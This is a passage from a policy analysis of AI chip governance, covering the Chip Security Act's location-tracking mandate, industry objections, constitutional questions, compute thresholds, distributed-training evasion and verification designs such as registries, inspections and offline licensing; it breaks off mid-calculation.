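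Some of this momentum had little to do with the merits of tracking. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned temporarily over spying allegations connected with one of the company's customers. House Speaker Mike Johnson then spoke of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt* (2026). The objections deserve the same scrutiny as they would without the scandal.

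### Backdoors and the kill-switch clause

Nvidia published its main objection in August 2025 under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argued that a control built into a chip is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as proof.

Supporters have a good reply to the comparison with Clipper. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for the bill, explains that ping-based software can't read the data on a chip or identify the model it is training. The software can't switch the chip off either, so a smuggled chip would keep running at full speed. Clipper, by contrast, was designed to give officials access to private conversations.

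Nvidia also rejected the comparison with phones, saying, as quoted by the Center for AI Safety, that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." The non-profit uses this distinction to defend location checks, since they could also be software that the owner installs. This defence is only partly right, because a data centre that turned off a compulsory check would be breaking the law, while phone owners are free to turn off their theft lock.

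Any new software can have bugs, and location-checking software would run on machines that hold very valuable models. The non-profit points out that the checks could build on attestation features chips already have, which should reduce the risk but won't remove it.

Supporters' description of the text is less convincing. The Center for AI Safety maintains that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause says that the act does not direct Commerce to require them, which is different from prohibiting Commerce from doing so, and it leaves Commerce's other export powers unchanged. The act also orders Commerce to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips and lets it require improvements later. A court might well infer that Congress didn't want kill switches, but Congress could have banned them in a single sentence if it had meant to.

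The non-profit also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion or tampering. But Huizenga's text would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide the information. Commerce might never use this power, but if it did, the government would have the central list that supporters say the act avoids. The list would be much less sensitive than a store of decryption keys, but still valuable to competitors and foreign spies.

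The worry about what comes next is also better founded than it was with Clipper, when critics were guessing at the government's intentions. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the act, says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Newsroom America, it would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. This is only one member's plan, and it may not become law. If it did, someone other than the chip's owner could block it from connecting, which is close to what Nvidia warned about.

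### Is the technology ready?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia representatives who worked with him on the technical questions told him that of course the company could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked about it.

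Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself. But other evidence supports it. The Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop", and adds that prototypes already run on the company's H100 chips. Martin reported on November 30 that Nvidia had decided to make some foreign cloud companies use its own tracking tool, which makes it even harder to argue that tracking can't be done.

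Nvidia has also changed its position on whether its chips are being smuggled. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a claim that Transformer disputed at the time. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, he told senators under oath that he regretfully believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. Chip companies earn money from each sale wherever the chip ends up, so they are not the best judges of how much smuggling there is.

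The association has a better case if "infeasible" refers to scale. A prototype can show that a chip answers a ping and signs its reply, but not how often a system covering a million chips would raise false alarms, or how well it would work on congested networks in dozens of countries. Trade associations wanted the technology validated at global scale before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a system globally without deploying it. A trial with a few thousand chips would avoid most of that problem, and CSET has already recommended a testing period before Commerce settles on one method.

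The bill also weakens the objection by requiring only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, so Commerce could not lawfully demand one that doesn't work. Many secure data centres are air-gapped, meaning they have no outside network connection, but their owners could rely on audits or attestations instead. The association's complaint is therefore a good reason to start with a trial but a weak reason to drop the bill.

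### Would foreign buyers leave?

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had weakened to satisfy US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia published its "no backdoors" statement within a week, so it had to reassure customers in China as well as persuade politicians in Washington. Beijing later denounced the plan to put the three measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

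The summons is evidence that talk of tracking can alarm a foreign government before any tracking exists. It is much weaker evidence that Nvidia would lose many sales under the act. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips anyway, so its officials had a reason to raise doubts about American ones whether or not they believed them. Other US rules also hurt those sales more. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200 chips to China and has told investors to expect no revenue from there, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily keep the best chips out of China altogether.

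Buyers in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Europe are a more serious concern, because tracking would give them one more reason to want an alternative to Nvidia. The Center for AI Safety argues that the United States will lose more of these customers without tracking, because its only other way to stop smuggling is to restrict sales to whole regions. This is plausible, and November's licensing rule for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, is one such restriction.

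Under the act, though, foreign buyers would have to accept tracking with no guarantee of looser export rules in return. Commerce would have to report any recommendations for loosening the rules on tracked chips, but nobody would have to act on them.

One part of the text deals directly with competition. Commerce would have to assess each year how well foreign AI chips compete with American ones. It could waive the act's requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if its other export powers had failed to deal with the spread of untracked foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions make a waiver hard to use. The annual assessment is more valuable, since it would give officials the kind of independent evidence they lacked in the Clipper dispute.

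### Critics who find the bill too weak

Some people object that the Chip Security Act would barely inconvenience smugglers. Rehman, a campaigner who says they have no legal experience, complains in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the audits are only "periodic". Unless inspectors arrived at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do, companies could move incriminating items first.

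Advance notice of inspections matters less for chips than for nuclear material, because the usual problem is that chips are missing, not that something is hidden on site. A company that has sold its chips to Shenzhen would have to produce those particular chips. Notice would help it if inspectors only counted boxes, since it could borrow machines or put labels on dummies. Neither trick would work if inspectors made each chip sign a fresh number with its own secret key. "Periodic" also doesn't rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could fix most of this problem in its regulations.

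The complaint about deadlines is harder to answer. The May 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to impose the main requirement, and the committee's version gave it a year. Rehman assumes that industry pressure caused the change, but doesn't show it. An estimated 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, or about 225,000 a year. At that rate, smugglers would move about 110,000 more during the extra six months. The estimate is very uncertain, and location checks would expose only some of those chips, so the delay would do less harm than that figure suggests, though the harm still isn't trivial. But the extra time allows for a public consultation and a trial, which the industry said were missing.

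Rehman also notes that the second stage became weaker, because Commerce "may" now require improved mechanisms that it finds appropriate, where before it had to. The post argues that the record of chip locations should be compulsory too, because it could help to verify a future treaty on AI. Anyone worried about surveillance would want to delete the provision for that record.

### Grassroots resistance or lobbying?

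The opposition is mostly lobbying. Besides the Semiconductor Industry Association, at least two software and technology trade groups have warned that tracking would hurt American competitiveness. Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the administration in September 2026 to remove or soften the defence bill's chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists against his earlier chip bill, the Gain AI Act, which Congress dropped from the previous year's defence package.

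The industry has some allies in politics. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, urged lawmakers in his column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to leave the measures out of the bill to avoid harming American chip companies. But neither party's leader on the Banking Committee took that side. Scott described its members as "of one mind" on keeping advanced chips from China, and Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, agreed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

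Businesses are also divided over the bill. In June 2026, a group of companies that track shipments of sensitive technology endorsed it (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). They would presumably win contracts from it, so their support deserves about as much scepticism as Nvidia's opposition.

There is little sign of a hobbyist campaign like the petition against Clipper. The simplest explanation is that the act wouldn't affect American hobbyists, since it exempts their gaming cards and everything else that stays in the United States. The people it would bind most directly run data centres abroad and can't vote in American elections. We can therefore infer almost nothing from hobbyists' silence about how they would react to tracking of their own machines.

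Academics and developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, did react when a rule affected their work more directly. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to be able to completely shut down any model that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that this "kill switch" would damage open development, because people would hesitate to build on a model that its creator might have to delete. The sponsor narrowed the requirement to copies under the developer's control, and the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

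Academics objected to SB 1047 because they depended on models that large companies gave away, though very few of them could have trained a model above the bill's threshold. Here too the protest is hard to separate from commercial interests, because the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in Li's company, campaigned against the bill. The episode suggests that researchers will fight a rule that restricts what they can use, even if it formally binds only others.

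### Right-to-compute laws

Some states have tried to block compute rules in advance. Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. It lets state and local governments restrict people from owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to laws. The act treats computing as an exercise of the rights to property and free expression.

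The law is less absolute than its name suggests. It names some interests that count as compelling, including stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres, such as noise. It also requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to adopt a risk management policy.

The sponsor was Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator who had also sponsored a 2023 law protecting cryptocurrency miners from local bans and discriminatory electricity rates. The Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana, campaigned for the new act. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, adopted a version, and legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio proposed their own measures. Such laws would benefit data-centre companies as well as hobbyists, and think tanks and legislators seem to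 have done the most to promote them.

These laws have no effect on the Chip Security Act or any other federal rule, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. In practice, Montana's act affects cities, counties and state agencies, which would have to defend their limits on computing in court. A later Montana legislature could repeal the act or write an exception into a new statute. A constitutional amendment, which some New Hampshire legislators wanted, would bind future legislatures too.

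### What the US Constitution might forbid

A federal rule on compute inside the United States would raise constitutional questions that export controls mostly avoid. Courts have said little about such rules, so the best guide is how they have treated other tools and records.

The speech argument starts from 1990s encryption rulings that source code is protected expression. Chips aren't code, but people need them to run code, and the Supreme Court has sometimes protected the materials that speech depends on. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), it struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The government would reply that a limit on very large clusters targets dangerous capabilities, whatever the owner wants to express. Courts would then probably apply the fairly lenient test under which Phil Karn lost his encryption case. A licence that depended on what a model was allowed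 to say would be much harder to defend.

Reporting rules raise a different speech problem because they compel companies to speak. A requirement to report how many chips a company owns would probably survive a court challenge, since many businesses already have to file factual reports. A requirement to publish opinions about a model's social harms is legally riskier. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech.

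The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, would matter most for monitoring. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records, because they reveal a person's movements. Servers don't travel with a person, so their location reveals much less. The drone pilots who challenged Remote ID lost partly because they flew in public. A data centre is private property, but a company that has told a regulator where its chips are would struggle to argue that the address is secret. It would have a better case against unlimited demands for records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court ruled that hotels must have a chance to contest a demand for their guest registers before being penalised, and cloud companies could ask for the same.

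Homes get the strongest protection. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house by pointing a thermal camera at it to detect heat from cannabis-growing lamps. Officials would likewise need a warrant to scan homes for heat from GPUs. The law on electricity records is less clear. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city utility's collection of smart-meter readings every 15 minutes was a search, since the readings show what goes on inside a home. But it found the search reasonable because the city was running a power grid, not looking for crimes. A city that used the readings to look for unlicensed chips would have a weaker defence.

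Exporters would have fewer ways to challenge decisions under the Chip Security Act than companies have under an ordinary domestic rule. Huizenga's text adopts the procedures of the 2018 export control law, which exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual statute on court review of federal agencies. Exporters could probably still bring constitutional claims, but one who merely thought a decision was unreasonable might be unable to sue. The judges in Daniel Bernstein's case objected to a similar lack of court review in the encryption rules. The act partly makes up for the limited court review by requiring Commerce to consult companies, academics and privacy experts before it writes the rules.

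## Where can a rule draw the line so that hobbyists and researchers are free of it?

A rule is least likely to affect hobbyists and researchers if it sets a threshold on the total computation of a training run, because only a few companies can reach the thresholds now in force. A threshold on the number of chips in one place works nearly as well if it starts in the thousands. Thresholds on single chips are easier to check, but one has already covered a gaming card. All of these thresholds go out of date, and lowering one to keep up brings it closer to covering ordinary owners.

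### Four places for a line

| What the rule measures | Whom it catches | Who escapes | What officials must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's performance | Buyers of the fastest chips, including some gaming cards | People who use a larger number of slower chips | The chip's specifications |
| Chips in one place | Data-centre operators | Operators who split their chips between sites | How many chips each site has |
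| Computation of a training run | Companies that train the largest models | Developers who get similar results from less training | Total operations, which usually only the developer knows |
| Type of user | Companies with a parent in a listed country | Companies that hide their owners | Who really controls the customer |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks rise gradually, but a threshold sorts everyone into two groups. Officials therefore have to compromise between a threshold that tracks the danger they care about and one they can measure.

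The US export rules of October 2023 combine a performance threshold with a test of who a chip is meant for. They score each chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do per second by the number of bits in each number, and taking the highest result. A data-centre chip needs a full licence for China if it scores 4,800 or more, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has high enough performance per square millimetre. CSET explains that a threshold of 1,600 alone would have caught discontinued chips and gaming cards that officials did not want to control. Officials therefore added the density test and asked whether a chip was "designed or marketed" for data centres. Chips that were not are free of the rule below 4,800 and need only an expedited licence for China above it.

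The user test depends on where a buyer has its headquarters. In CSET's examples, Alibaba's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia probably wouldn't get a licence for Nvidia's H100 chip, but a French cloud company's subsidiary there probably would.

Cluster thresholds vary much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three of them, by Scher and colleagues, Miotti, and Aguirre, limit a cluster's processing speed. The revoked 2023 US order also had a speed limit, but Ansari notes that it applied only to clusters with fast networking. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so we can convert each limit into a number of H100s.

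| Rule or proposal | Consequence | Limit (operations per second) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Registration and monitoring | Set in chips | 16 |
| Miotti | Licence or monitoring | 10^17 | 100 |
| Aguirre | Licence or monitoring | 10^18 | 1,000 |
| Miotti | Ban | 10^19 | 10,000 |
| Aguirre | Ban | 10^20 | 100,000 |
| 2023 US order | Reporting | 10^20 | 100,000 |

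A university with 256 H100s would face monitoring under the two strictest proposals and nothing under the others. A hobbyist would need about 76 of Nvidia's best gaming cards to match even 16 H100s.

### How far a hobbyist is from the training thresholds

Two thresholds for training compute are in force. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk and requires its developer to carry out safety evaluations. California's SB 53 requires developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million.

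If each chip does *r* useful operations per second, *N* chips need

*C* / (*N* × *r*)

seconds to complete a run of *C* operations. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so suppose an H100 manages 40% of its maximum speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. One chip would then need

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds

to reach California's threshold, which is about 7,900 years. Ten thousand chips would need about 290 days.

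The gaming card in the comparison is Nvidia's RTX 5090. It can do 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*, or about 84 trillion at 40% of that speed. The university cluster has 256 H100s, a standard Nvidia configuration and more than many universities own.

| Machine | Time to reach the EU's 10^25 | Time to reach California's 10^26 |
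|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 3,800 years | 38,000 years |
| One H100 | 790 years | 7,900 years |
| 256 H100s | 3.1 years | 31 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 29 days | 290 days |

These figures overstate what the gaming card can do, because they leave out memory. Training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so the card's 32 gigabytes limit it to models of about two billion parameters. Many current models are hundreds of times larger.

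Even if the university ran all 256 chips for 30 days, it would perform about 2.7 × 10^23 operations, less than 3% of the EU's threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicted that only a few companies would manage a run of 10^26 operations, and only once or twice a year.

Some proposals would restrict researchers much more. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring training runs from 10^22 operations and banning those above 10^24. A run on the 256 chips would reach the monitoring threshold in about 27 hours and the ban threshold in under four months.

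Checking a training threshold is harder than setting one. Ansari finds that the existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and no government has an independent way to verify them. A rough check is possible for ordinary language models, because training takes about

*C* = 6 × *P* × *D*

operations, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. An auditor could compare that with the company's records, but the company also keeps the records.

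### What happened when export rules reached gaming cards

BIS announced an exemption for consumer chips along with the October 2023 rules, but Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, was too powerful to qualify. Nvidia confirmed that the card would need a licence, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023). A week after announcing the rules, the government brought them into force early for Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The gaming card kept the original date of November 17. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 4090 Subject to China Export Restrictions Starting November 17* (2023) called the card "a perhaps unintended casualty".

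The RTX 4090 was only slightly above the export threshold of 4,800. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* gives its speed as 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure is doubled by a shortcut that skips zeros, which the export score leaves out. The score is therefore about 660 × 8, or 5,280. A version for China needed to lose only a little over 9% of that performance to fall below the threshold, and Nvidia made one, the RTX 4090 D.

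Its successor, the RTX 5090 D, had reduced AI performance, but new US restrictions in 2025 reportedly ended its sales too (TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China*). Nvidia then prepared a third card for China, the RTX 5090 D V2, for release that August (Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Export Compliant GeForce RTX 5090 D V2 GPU Launches In China* (2025)). SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China* reported that the new limit was 1.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. The third card had 1.34, down from 1.79 in the full version, and 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. Games were expected to run about as well as before.

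That was a fairly good outcome for gamers, since the cuts mostly affected AI and other professional work. But Wccftech's *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA's RTX 5090 D v2* mentions reports that AI companies were refitting the card with up to 48 gigabytes of memory, more than the unrestricted version has. The added memory does not restore the lost bandwidth, but it lets the card hold a larger model. Nvidia had designed the card to fall just within the export limits, as drone makers did with the 250-gram limit, but buyers with a workshop could partly undo the cuts.

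In 2026 China itself blocked imports of the third card, the RTX 5090D V2. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* reports that China had given no official reason, though Asia Times connects the block with Beijing's wider push for domestic chips. Meanwhile, the full RTX 5090 was selling for $5,300 on South Korea's grey market.

The 2023 rule was also poorly targeted. On CSET's reading, an exporter needed an expedited licence to ship an RTX 4090 to a gamer in China, but no licence to ship the same card to a subsidiary of Baidu, a Chinese AI company, in Vietnam. The rule inconvenienced people with no interest in training large models and left an obvious way around it for companies that wanted to train them.

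Location-tracking proposals no longer cover gaming cards. The Senate's May 2025 bill (GovInfo) defined covered chips by their export classification, which would probably have included the most powerful gaming cards sold abroad. Huizenga's June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act exempts anything not designed or marketed for data centres, and requires the Commerce Department to keep updating the definition to preserve that exemption.

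### Why thresholds age

A fixed chip threshold covers more products every few years, much as the 40-bit limit on exported encryption protected users less each year. The RTX 5090 is about 27% faster than the RTX 4090, compared like for like. Another gain of that size would put the successor to any gaming card that now scores above about 3,780 over the 4,800 threshold.

Researchers' budgets also buy more computing power each year. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses an estimate that AI chips' performance per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year. If the university with 256 H100s keeps replacing them at the same cost, in about three and a half years it could have enough computing power to cross the EU's threshold with a year-long run, though its work would be no more dangerous than before.

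Setting the line too high is probably worse for safety than setting it too low. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the line. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years at the slow rate, or in under seven months at the fast one.

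*The Closing Window* suggests that control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. An RTX 5090 does about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in a year, so the compute needed to train such a model would have to fall about 38,000-fold from 10^26 operations. That would take nearly ten years at the slow rate and about two and a half at the fast one. These estimates assume that gaming cards don't improve, but they also ignore the card's small memory and assume that methods developed on large clusters work equally well on one card. That last assumption is particularly doubtful.

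Some capable models already fall below the thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a third of the EU's threshold. It matched or beat GPT-4 on most standard tests, though GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V3 therefore used less than a sixth of the computation, a reduction of nearly threefold a year, which is in line with the slow estimate. Rahman's table also includes an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. If that is right, the model was below California's threshold, although its developer may have crossed it with another model.

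These large models needed far more computing power than a hobbyist has, but they show that a model can be near the frontier and still fall below a line drawn a year or two earlier.

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it replies. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that every existing threshold counts training and none places a duty on inference (running a trained model). It concludes that training thresholds can identify models that deserve a closer look, but can't govern what happens to them afterwards.

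### Spreading the work over many small sites

Newer training methods let separate sites exchange far less data, because each site works alone for many steps and then compresses what it sends to the others. Rahman built a simulator to test whether a well-funded developer could use these methods to stay below every proposed registration limit. Each site would have an ordinary broadband connection and the equivalent of no more than 16 H100s.

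The simulated developer could exceed the EU's threshold with about $31 million of hardware and California's with about $3.8 billion. The $31 million is roughly three times the cost of using one data centre.

The money would also buy a worse model than the same number of operations would produce in a single data centre. Copies of the model diverge when sites train them separately, and each site has too little memory for a model of the ideal size. Rahman estimates that the run of 10^26 operations would produce a model only as good as one trained in a single data centre with about 2 × 10^25 well-organised operations. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since developers often prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

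Real experiments have been much smaller than the simulated runs. The largest published run using this family of methods, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. It matched Llama 2, a 2023 model, with much less training data. The cost estimates near 10^24 operations are therefore fairly believable, but the estimate for 10^26 extrapolates far beyond anything researchers have tried. Cluster limits alone can't stop a determined company from passing the EU's threshold, but splitting a run of 10^26 operations across small clusters still looks feasible only for a government or one of the richest companies.

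Rahman doubts that officials could catch such a network by watching internet traffic, and calls limits on home broadband politically unpalatable. The more promising countermeasures are chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections. A scattered network needs more chips than a single data centre, so it is easier to notice in a registry. Registries also suit hobbyists, because a registry of data-centre chips would not include theirs.

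Rahman also wants registration limits to count memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes, the same as 40 RTX 5090s. At that level, it would take about half as many gaming cards to reach a memory limit as to reach a speed limit. Almost every hobbyist would still fall below the memory limit, but a university laboratory that bought gaming cards because they were cheap could exceed it.

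### Exemptions, revisions and shared computers

The simplest remedy is to exempt small-scale work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so that checks don't intrude on smaller projects. Three thousand H100s running for 90 days do about 9 × 10^24 operations, so that scale is close to where the EU drew its line. Developers could exploit the exemption by splitting a large project among many small groups of chips, and Baker and colleagues accept that governments would also have to rule out large, scattered collections of chips.

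Under a product exemption, such as the one for gaming cards, owners don't have to prove anything about themselves. Companies can exploit it by buying the exempt product in bulk, and the refitted cards in China suggest that some already do. Officials could keep the exemption for individual buyers but examine orders for hundreds of cards, since looking only at how a chip is marketed won't solve this problem.

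Exempting universities by name is probably the riskiest choice. Kondi's study of smuggling routes included purchases by Chinese universities, and a company could fund a laboratory to use the chips there. The exemption also wouldn't cover independent researchers or hobbyists. The FAA's flying sites had the same flaw, since only schools and recognised organisations could apply for one.

Revising a threshold periodically is a more direct way to keep it from becoming outdated. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the European Commission can change its threshold without a full vote in Parliament. According to CSET, the Biden administration believed its chip export rules would need an update every year. But until the next update, companies can still sell anything within the old limits, as Nvidia did between 2022 and 2023.

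Moving the threshold in either direction also causes problems. If the Commission cut it threefold each year, to keep up with the slowest estimate of progress in training methods, a university that used its 256 H100s for a full year would cross it after about a year of cuts. One gaming card would cross it after seven or eight. Raising the threshold would keep researchers exempt, but it would also exempt models that regulators had recently thought worth checking. A better compromise is to leave the threshold high and let regulators add individual models that do badly in safety tests, although someone would have to test the models first.

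Governments could also give researchers time on a shared public computer, as the US National Science Foundation began doing in a pilot scheme in January 2024. Academics would not need to own controlled chips or report on them. The operator can count each project's operations, so nobody would have to rely on a developer's own figures. The main loophole is that a researcher could pass results or access to a barred company, or several researchers could each run part of a larger job. Operators could look for both by checking identities and comparing projects. But whoever allocates the time also decides which research goes ahead, and the scheme does not help hobbyists who want to experiment at home.

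## Which designs are both hard to evade and acceptable to those they bind?

A registry of large owners, customer checks by cloud companies and surprise inspections of data centres come closest to meeting both tests. Ordinary owners would barely notice them, and someone who evades one of them gains only a batch of chips or a single account. A lock inside the chip could go further by making a smuggled chip useless. But nobody has publicly shown a lock that can withstand a rich and determined owner, and foreign buyers have good reason to distrust whoever keeps the key.

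### Six designs and their readiness

Ansari sorts mechanisms into four levels of readiness: those that work today, near-term ones that need engineering but no new research, those that need research because nobody has a working prototype, and those that are speculative.

| Design | What outsiders learn | Who can stop a chip | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of large owners | Who owns which chips, and where | Nobody | Near-term |
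| Customer checks by cloud companies | Who rents chips, and for how many hours | The cloud company, by closing an account | Near-term |
| Inspection of data centres | How many chips are on site, and anything else inspectors see | Nobody directly | Works today |
| Offline licensing: a chip needs a renewed permit to run | That the chip's owner still wants to use it | Whoever issues the permits | Needs research |
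| Fixed set: a limit on linking chips into large clusters | Little or nothing | Nobody, unless someone can change the limit later | Speculative inside the chip, near-term outside it |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG): a sealed second processor that checks or enforces agreed rules | Only the claim that the owner proves | Nobody if it only checks, otherwise whoever sets the rules | Needs research |

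Ansari made these ratings alone from published work, so a chip company's private research could be further ahead, but other studies broadly agree with them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most of the methods they examined needed years of research before they could be used. Baker and colleagues expect people could get round the technical checks until research makes substantial progress, but think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews would need little preparation.

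### Records, customer checks and inspectors

A registry gives each chip an identity and records its owners from the factory onwards. Much of this information already exists. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch could place only 15% of the chips in particular buildings, so owners are much easier to find than sites. The paper estimates that about a million chips might still have no known owner after further work.

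A registry would mostly prevent the number of unrecorded chips from growing. Few factories make advanced chips, so officials could record new ones as they leave the production line and would only have to search for the older ones once. But smugglers will enter false information in the registry.

Cloud companies could check customers much as banks do. They would ask who owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for, then keep a running total of its chip-hours. They wouldn't need to look at its code or data. If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a training run that reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations takes

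10^25 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours.

A student who rents eight chips for a month uses 5,760 chip-hours, less than 0.1% of the threshold. A company could therefore question only customers who reach, say, 1% of it, or about 69,000 chip-hours.

Customers can evade this check by splitting their work between providers. Ansari cites a calculation that training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, could in theory have appeared as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Providers could catch this by comparing records, though their customers would lose some privacy. They could also use software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic. Such software has reached 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

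Inspectors can count chips, check their identities and install cameras, but inspections can also fail badly. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. One announced visit is therefore weak evidence that chips will stay where they are. Permanent cameras or a surprise second visit would have made this trick much harder.

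Inspectors also have to know where to go. In one test described by *How to Catch a GPU*, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning. The paper does not rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undetected if its owner actively hides it. A registry partly makes up for this, because unaccounted-for chips can suggest to inspectors that a hidden site exists.

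### Offline licensing

An offline licence works like prepaid credit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into a licence, a meter and a way of slowing the chip down.

1. The chip produces a new random number, and its owner sends the number to the licensing body.
2. The licensing body signs a licence for that number and that amount of work.
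3. The chip checks the signature and adds the work to its allowance.
4. A meter reduces the allowance as the chip runs.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down. One proposal would cut it to 1% of its normal speed.

The meter could count clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, a licence for about 9.1 × 10^14 cycles lasts a week of continuous use. The licensing body learns that the chip is in use but not what it computes.

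A chip that stops by default unless it receives new permission will stop even if it is smuggled and has no internet connection. Most remote controls fail in that case because nobody can send the chip an "off" signal. Representative Bill Foster's planned 2027 bill would require a similar design.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small locks in each chip. Each lock controls a small part of the chip's work and checks its own licence. A lock needs at most about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects the locks would need more transistors once designers add protection against physical attacks.

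The number of locks is what makes the chip hard to unlock. Suppose an attacker can disable one lock without harming the chip 99.9% of the time, and has to disable all 10,000. The chance of success is

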